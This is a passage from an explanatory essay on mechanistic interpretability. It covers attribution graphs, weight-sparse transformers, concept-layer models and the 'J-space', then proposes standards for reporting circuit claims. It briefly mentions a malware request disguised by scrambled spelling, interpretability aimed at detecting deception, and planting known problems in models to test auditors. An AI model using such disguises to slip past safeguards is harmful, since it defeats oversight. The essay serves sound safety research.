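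Other failures come from the features. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A graph also shows only active features, so it omits cases where the model's answer depends on switching a feature off.

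Human labour also limits the method. Anthropic says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At that rate, researchers can study only some examples of what a model does.

### Models with very few connections

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has very few input and output connections.

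They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

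The circuit for quotation marks, which has nine connections, is one of the few in any language model to be described so completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to close, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

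The best evidence that these explanations are useful comes from nested lists in Python, where the model must output either one closing bracket or two. Its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and produces two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would distinguish them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the model does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

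Gao's team interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand. The team chose these three because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even a complete account of a circuit leaves most of the network around it unexplained. For example, the four components that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured coverage without choosing a task first. They sampled individual weights from MLP layers and tested whether a short description could identify where in ordinary text each weight matters. A language model wrote the descriptions as small programs. A description passed if restoring the deleted weight only where the description applied repaired most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired little.

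If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is active only where description $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring the weight only where the description applies leaves the loss 2 units too high, so it recovers 0.8 of the increase. Restoring it only everywhere else leaves the loss 9 units too high, so it recovers 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1 - 0.1$, which is 0.8 and above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. They also rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of the text.

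| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the description | Weights that reliably pass on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training helps, but 85% of the sampled weights in the best model have no description that passes. The drop between the columns also shows how easily a language model can describe a pattern that isn't there. Researchers have similarly found apparently interpretable features in random networks. A description that passes identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

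Drori repeated Gao's main experiments and argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that the extracted circuits may not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The objection is weaker for the bracket circuit, because the failure predicted from that circuit also occurred in the full model.

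### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao's team expects sparse models will never match the largest models. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and its circuits, but the team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

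Researchers have tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. If the translation works, they can find a readable circuit in the sparse model, change one of its values and apply the corresponding change to the dense model. When they switched the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a smaller effect.

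These results show that the dense and sparse models store some information in corresponding ways, but not that they use the same circuit. Both models had only four layers.

### Labelled concepts in a language model

Guide Labs makes only one stage of its model interpretable, which avoids most of the disadvantage of making the whole model interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in masked words. They inserted a layer of concepts between the transformer and the final matrix that produces the logits. To train this layer, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text.

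The vector that reaches the final matrix is the sum of a part made of labelled concepts, a part made of learned concepts without labels, and a remainder. The logit for a word $y$ therefore splits exactly:

$$\ell_y = W_y\cdot h_{\text{labelled}} + W_y\cdot h_{\text{unlabelled}} + W_y\cdot r.$$

Researchers can read how much each concept contributed to a word and change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept. The concept layer has only 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments, the loss in capability did not grow with scale, and more of the predictions passed through the concepts in larger models.

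Apart from a rescaling step, the logits of any transformer are also an exact sum of contributions from its heads and MLP layers. Steerling adds names for some of the terms. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept should be, and it does nearly all the computation. Steerling is therefore interpretable in which concepts it uses to choose a word, but the algorithm that activates them remains a black box. For example, if the model solved an arithmetic problem correctly, the concept layer might show that a concept for arithmetic had raised the right number's logit, but not how the model had found the number.

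### Thoughts a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also concerns what a model represents more than how it computes. They looked for the representations that Claude is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. They call these the J-space, after the Jacobian lens, the technique they used to find them. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

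The J-space seems to hold intermediate results that many parts of the model can use. Anthropic reports that once the representation of France is active there, the model can recall France's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still converse normally but lost abilities such as reasoning silently through several steps.

Unusually, this finding concerns the organisation of a whole large model, and interventions support it. But it doesn't identify an algorithm like the rotation used for modular addition. Knowing that "France" is available to the rest of the model doesn't explain how the model gets from France to Paris. In the experiment, the model could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without the J-space, which gives an idea of how much lies outside it.

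The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, discuss the comparison with the brain and say that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. A claim to have found a learned algorithm does not depend on whether the comparison holds.

### Should researchers aim for a complete explanation?

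Given these results, researchers can aim for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, or work on measurable tasks related to safety, which they call pragmatic interpretability. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to the pragmatic approach in late 2025.

The case for the pragmatic approach is that it gives useful results sooner and those results can be checked. An engineer who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions can measure whether a method helps, compare it with simpler methods and drop it if it does no better, all without knowing what most of the model does. Transluce's researchers corrected Llama's mistake about 9.9 and 9.11 without knowing how it compares decimals. Researchers have so far completely explained only small networks, and people need to make decisions about much larger models now.

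Supporters of the ambitious approach can reply that a measured success applies only to the conditions someone measured. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a change to the activations that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Success on the test prompts doesn't establish that the change will work against a new way of tricking the model. They argue that researchers who rely on measurable tasks still need causal reasoning to say when success should carry over. Explanations can help with this, as when Gao's bracket circuit was used to predict failures on lists unlike those in the original task. Ruling out a behaviour altogether still requires a complete explanation.

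Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger models, rather than reverse-engineer the largest ones directly. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside that his team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The team also proposes bridging a sparse model to a large one only for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. This would bring the two approaches closer together, since the team would no longer be trying to explain the whole model.

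The ambitious approach would look much less promising if circuits for harder tasks grew too large for people or automated tools to understand, even in sparse models. Gao's team accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Pragmatists would have reason to reconsider if methods that did well on their chosen tasks kept failing in practice in ways they could have predicted from a mechanistic explanation. They would also have reason to reconsider if a bridged sparse model could explain a large model's behaviour with reasonable effort.

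The coverage figures for today's largest models support the pragmatic approach as a way to get useful results soon. But a tool can be useful even when the model remains a black box, so success at measurable tasks doesn't prove that anyone has identified the model's algorithms.

Dario Amodei's target for Anthropic is less than a complete explanation but much more than a set of successful case studies. In an April 2025 essay, which *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes, he described people's ignorance of how their own AI systems work as essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

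2027 is less than three months away, and none of the results above shows that Anthropic has reached this goal. They don't measure progress towards it either, because knowing that researchers get a satisfying graph on a quarter of prompts is of little help in estimating what share of a model's problems they would catch. A direct test would be to plant known problems in models and count how many an interpretability team finds without being told what to look for. The scrambled malware request is a reason for caution about the result, because problems are especially likely to appear on unusual inputs and the features explained almost nothing on that one.

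## What a claim of identification should report

Researchers can explain only a small part of a large model, so anyone who relies on that part needs to know exactly what the researchers have shown about it. A summary like "this attention head copies the name" could mean that the name can be read from the head's output, that the head affects the model's answers, or that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without the head.

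Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association claim is that two things occur together. An intervention claim is about what happens, usually on average, when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

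Joshi and colleagues also borrow some terms from statistics and causal inference for stating a claim precisely. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. Let $D(x)$ be the right name's lead over the wrong one on prompt $x$, and $D_{h\leftarrow x'}(x)$ its lead when the output of head $h$ comes from a run on another prompt, $x'$. The effect in a single case is

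$$S(x,x') = D_{h\leftarrow x'}(x) - D(x),$$

and the estimand for "this head affects the answer" could be the average of $S$ over all the prompts that the claim covers.

The intervention class is the set of changes the claim is about, such as replacing the head's output with its output on sentences with other names. Setting the output to zero is a different intervention and may have a different effect. A claim should also state its equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that this set can be very large even for a tiny XOR network.

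### One sentence, three claims

As a claim of association, "this attention head copies the name" means that the name can be read from the head's output. A researcher could support this by training a simple classifier on that output and checking that it identifies the name in new sentences. But the rest of the model might not use the head's output. An earlier layer could have written the name into the residual stream, and the components that produce the answer could read it from there, independently of this head.

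As a claim about an intervention, "this head copies names" means that changing the head's output changes which name gets the higher logit. To test this, the researcher runs the model on sentences about Mary and replaces the head's output with its output on matching sentences about Anna. If the head copies names, Mary's logit should fall and Anna's should rise, on average. Even if they do, other heads may also copy names, and this head may not copy them in other kinds of sentence.

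As a counterfactual claim, the sentence means that on one particular prompt the model answered "Mary" because this head copied it. An average can't establish that. If replacing the head's output lowers Mary's lead by 4 on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average reduction is 2, but the reduction isn't 2 on any prompt. The researcher has to make the change on the prompt in question and specify how the rest of the model is allowed to respond. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name movers are missing. If they are free to respond, the model may still answer "Mary", but if the researcher freezes them, it may not. Neither result can be assumed to hold on other prompts.

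Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change to one prompt, because researchers can run the network again on exactly the same input. It fits claims in everyday terms better, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would amount to recognising the harm.

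### How often claims outrun the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They used a language model for the main classification and checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method justified, which fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space is probably not the reason.

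These figures measure how readers might take the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using them as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The classification is also uncertain. Seven language models sorted the claims independently, and all seven agreed on the strength of the wording for only 34% of claims. The model behind the main classification found a gap in only 42% of claims when given a fixed prompt.

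Even the team's own materials classify "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual word in the instructions to the language models but as a word for association in the checklist for authors. The two documents also differ on whether swapping activations between inputs gives interventional or counterfactual evidence. An author can avoid this problem by describing the change and its effect, because readers then don't have to agree on what "encodes" means.

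### Reporting a circuit

A claim about a circuit needs further detail because the result depends partly on the extraction procedure. After experiments on Lean proofs, Sheng and Fu recommended that authors report which circuit they extracted, the extraction rule, the permitted loss, how they scored components and broke ties, and how they compared circuits, including against a random baseline.

Authors have to say which circuit they mean because a single model can yield several. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact circuit that preserved the model's predictions and a wider one that also included the components passing information in and out. For a third kind, they ranked the components, tested circuits made of the $k$ highest-ranked ones, and chose the smallest whose loss stayed within a budget $\tau$:

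$$k^* = \min\{k : L(C_k) \le \tau\}.$$

Suppose circuits with 10, 20 and 40 components have losses of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The smallest circuit within a loss budget of 0.12 has 20 components, and the smallest within a budget of 0.06 has 40. The budget can also change how models rank. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the order changed when they raised the budget from 0.04 to 0.08. Sometimes no circuit they tested met the budget, and the procedure returned one anyway, so authors should report both the budget and how often the returned circuit fails to meet it.

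A random baseline is necessary because a high overlap can arise by chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the ten highest-scoring groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. The two extractions did rank the groups more similarly than chance would predict.

### Chance, samples and new inputs

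When a statistical test compares an explanation with a stated alternative, it matters which one the researcher assumes at the start. The equivalence test by Shi and colleagues assumes that the circuit performs as well as the model, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data to show otherwise. Their comparison with random circuits assumes that the circuit is no more faithful than most of them. This is a better starting point for someone claiming a discovery, because the data have to overturn it.

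Researchers who run many tests should also expect some false positives. With 100 useless components and a 5% threshold, about five will look important by chance. Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which would give 0.05% here.

Other errors come from the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample, like an opinion poll result. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each connection on individual prompts. A connection's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. Faster methods that estimate the effects from gradients added so much noise that the variation often exceeded the average effect.

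The team then measured how much this affects the final circuit. They used bootstrap resampling, which builds a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original, so some prompts are repeated and others are missing. They did this 100 times for each of three tasks and three models and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Circuits were less stable in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2 small.

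Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. They also recommend varying the search settings and the intervention. In one version of Llama, two of the settings they tried gave circuits for the "later year" task with an overlap of only 0.086.

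These results are weaker evidence about good circuits than they seem, because the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs, so many were poor explanations. The overlap also counts every connection equally, so it could be low even when circuits share a stable core, like the 11 connections that Chen's team found in all 20 of their circuits for naming the indirect object. But an author who extracts one circuit from one dataset can't know whether it has such a core.

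Researchers need to compare several trained models to learn whether a model trained from different starting weights would use the same circuit, because resampling prompts doesn't reveal this. They also need to state which other models their claim covers, though Trott says the field has no clear principles for deciding that.

Researchers can also easily adjust an explanation after seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* briefly recommends pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan, and often their predictions, before they collect the data. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Before running a model on a new kind of input, interpretability researchers could record how their explanation predicts it will behave. A correct prediction is especially convincing if it is surprising, like the prediction from Gao's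 circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets.

The table combines these proposals.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The name can be read from this head's output | Success on new sentences, compared with the same test on a randomised network | Crediting training with information that any network would pass on |
| This head affects the answer | A stated intervention, its average effect on stated prompts, and the effect of the same intervention on random heads | Mistaking a correlation for something the model uses |
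| This head caused the answer on this prompt | The intervention on that prompt, with a statement of what the rest of the model could do in response | Treating an average as true of every case |
| These components form a circuit for the task | The extraction rule and permitted loss, a comparison with random circuits, and the overlap across resampled datasets | Mistaking an accident of the prompts or settings for a mechanism |
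| This is the algorithm | Interventions on its intermediate values, a comparison with a named rival, and predictions on new inputs made in advance | Accepting the first description that fits |
| This is the only explanation | A search for others, and a description of those that the evidence can't rule out | Presenting one of many explanations as unique |
| Two models share a circuit | The same extraction in both, the level of comparison, the rule for ties, and a random baseline | Mistaking an effect of the procedure for a similarity between models |
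| Other models do the same | Tests on models trained from different starting weights, and a statement of which models the claim covers | Generalising from one model |

### Two earlier results by these standards

Nanda's study of modular addition largely meets these standards, partly because they are easy to meet with small networks. The team ran all 12,769 inputs, so they didn't need to resample them. They compared the effect of removing the key frequencies with that of removing others, and trained more networks from different starting weights. The results are strong evidence that the networks rely on a few frequencies.

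The evidence for how the network combines the two numbers is weaker. The team reported how well their formula fitted the logits but had no rival formula to compare it with, since Zhong's team had not yet proposed the Pizza formula. They also didn't swap intermediate values between inputs. A more cautious claim would have been that the network depends on waves at these frequencies and produces logits close to the formula's, by a method only partly known.

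Wang's study of GPT-2 small specified the model, the sentence templates, the ablation and the measure of success. To show that the name movers copy names, the team compared them with an average head. They also reported that their circuit failed their own completeness test, but they did not explain what the MLP layers contribute. Other teams later added the comparison with random circuits, the results under different ablations, and the tests on prompts that repeat both names. The resampling results of Méloux and colleagues don't show how stable Wang's circuit is, because those results come from automatic searches and Wang's team found the 26 heads by hand.

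The study supports the claim that these heads account for much of how GPT-2 small chooses the name in sentences where only one name is repeated. Including this limit in the claim makes readers less likely to apply the explanation to sentences that repeat both names.

### Are the standards realistic?

Some of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can reuse stored activations for resampling and that some random baselines need at most one run of the model. With $B$ randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions can give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

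Other checks take a lot of computation or human time. Measuring the exact effect of every connection takes about two runs per connection for each prompt, so 100 prompts on a model with 30,000 connections, roughly as many as in GPT-2 small, would take six million runs. More computing power doesn't help when people do most of the analysis. Gao's team spent about a day interpreting each of their simplest circuits, and nobody will do that 100 times to see whether the interpretation changes. A reasonable compromise is to resample the automatic part of the analysis and have a second person interpret the circuit independently.

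Strict standards could also discourage researchers from publishing early observations that later turn out to be important. Joshi and colleagues say they don't want their checklist to discourage exploratory work or raise barriers to publication. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. This exemption makes sense as long as authors say their work is exploratory. A researcher who notices a pattern in one set of prompts can publish it as a hypothesis, and others can then test it on another set.

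Research on the largest models is less likely to meet every standard. Nobody can run every input, and a company won't train its largest model several times just to see whether a circuit reappears. But researchers can meet most of the standards by making a narrower claim instead of providing more evidence. They can report a circuit found in one model as a finding about that model. They can also say how often their method fails, as Anthropic's researchers did when they estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

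This flexibility doesn't help someone who needs the broader claim, such as an engineer who has to rule out a second mechanism. If a paper follows the standards and reports that it didn't look for one, the engineer can see that the evidence is missing and should treat the question as open.

So far these standards are recommendations from individual research teams, though researchers already follow parts of them. Sheng and Fu report bootstrap confidence intervals for their main comparison and cite Méloux and colleagues. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a random ranking for comparison. Shi and colleagues have released software that runs their tests. Méloux and colleagues presented their proposal at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, but that doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, and they say the field still has to discuss where to set the thresholds.
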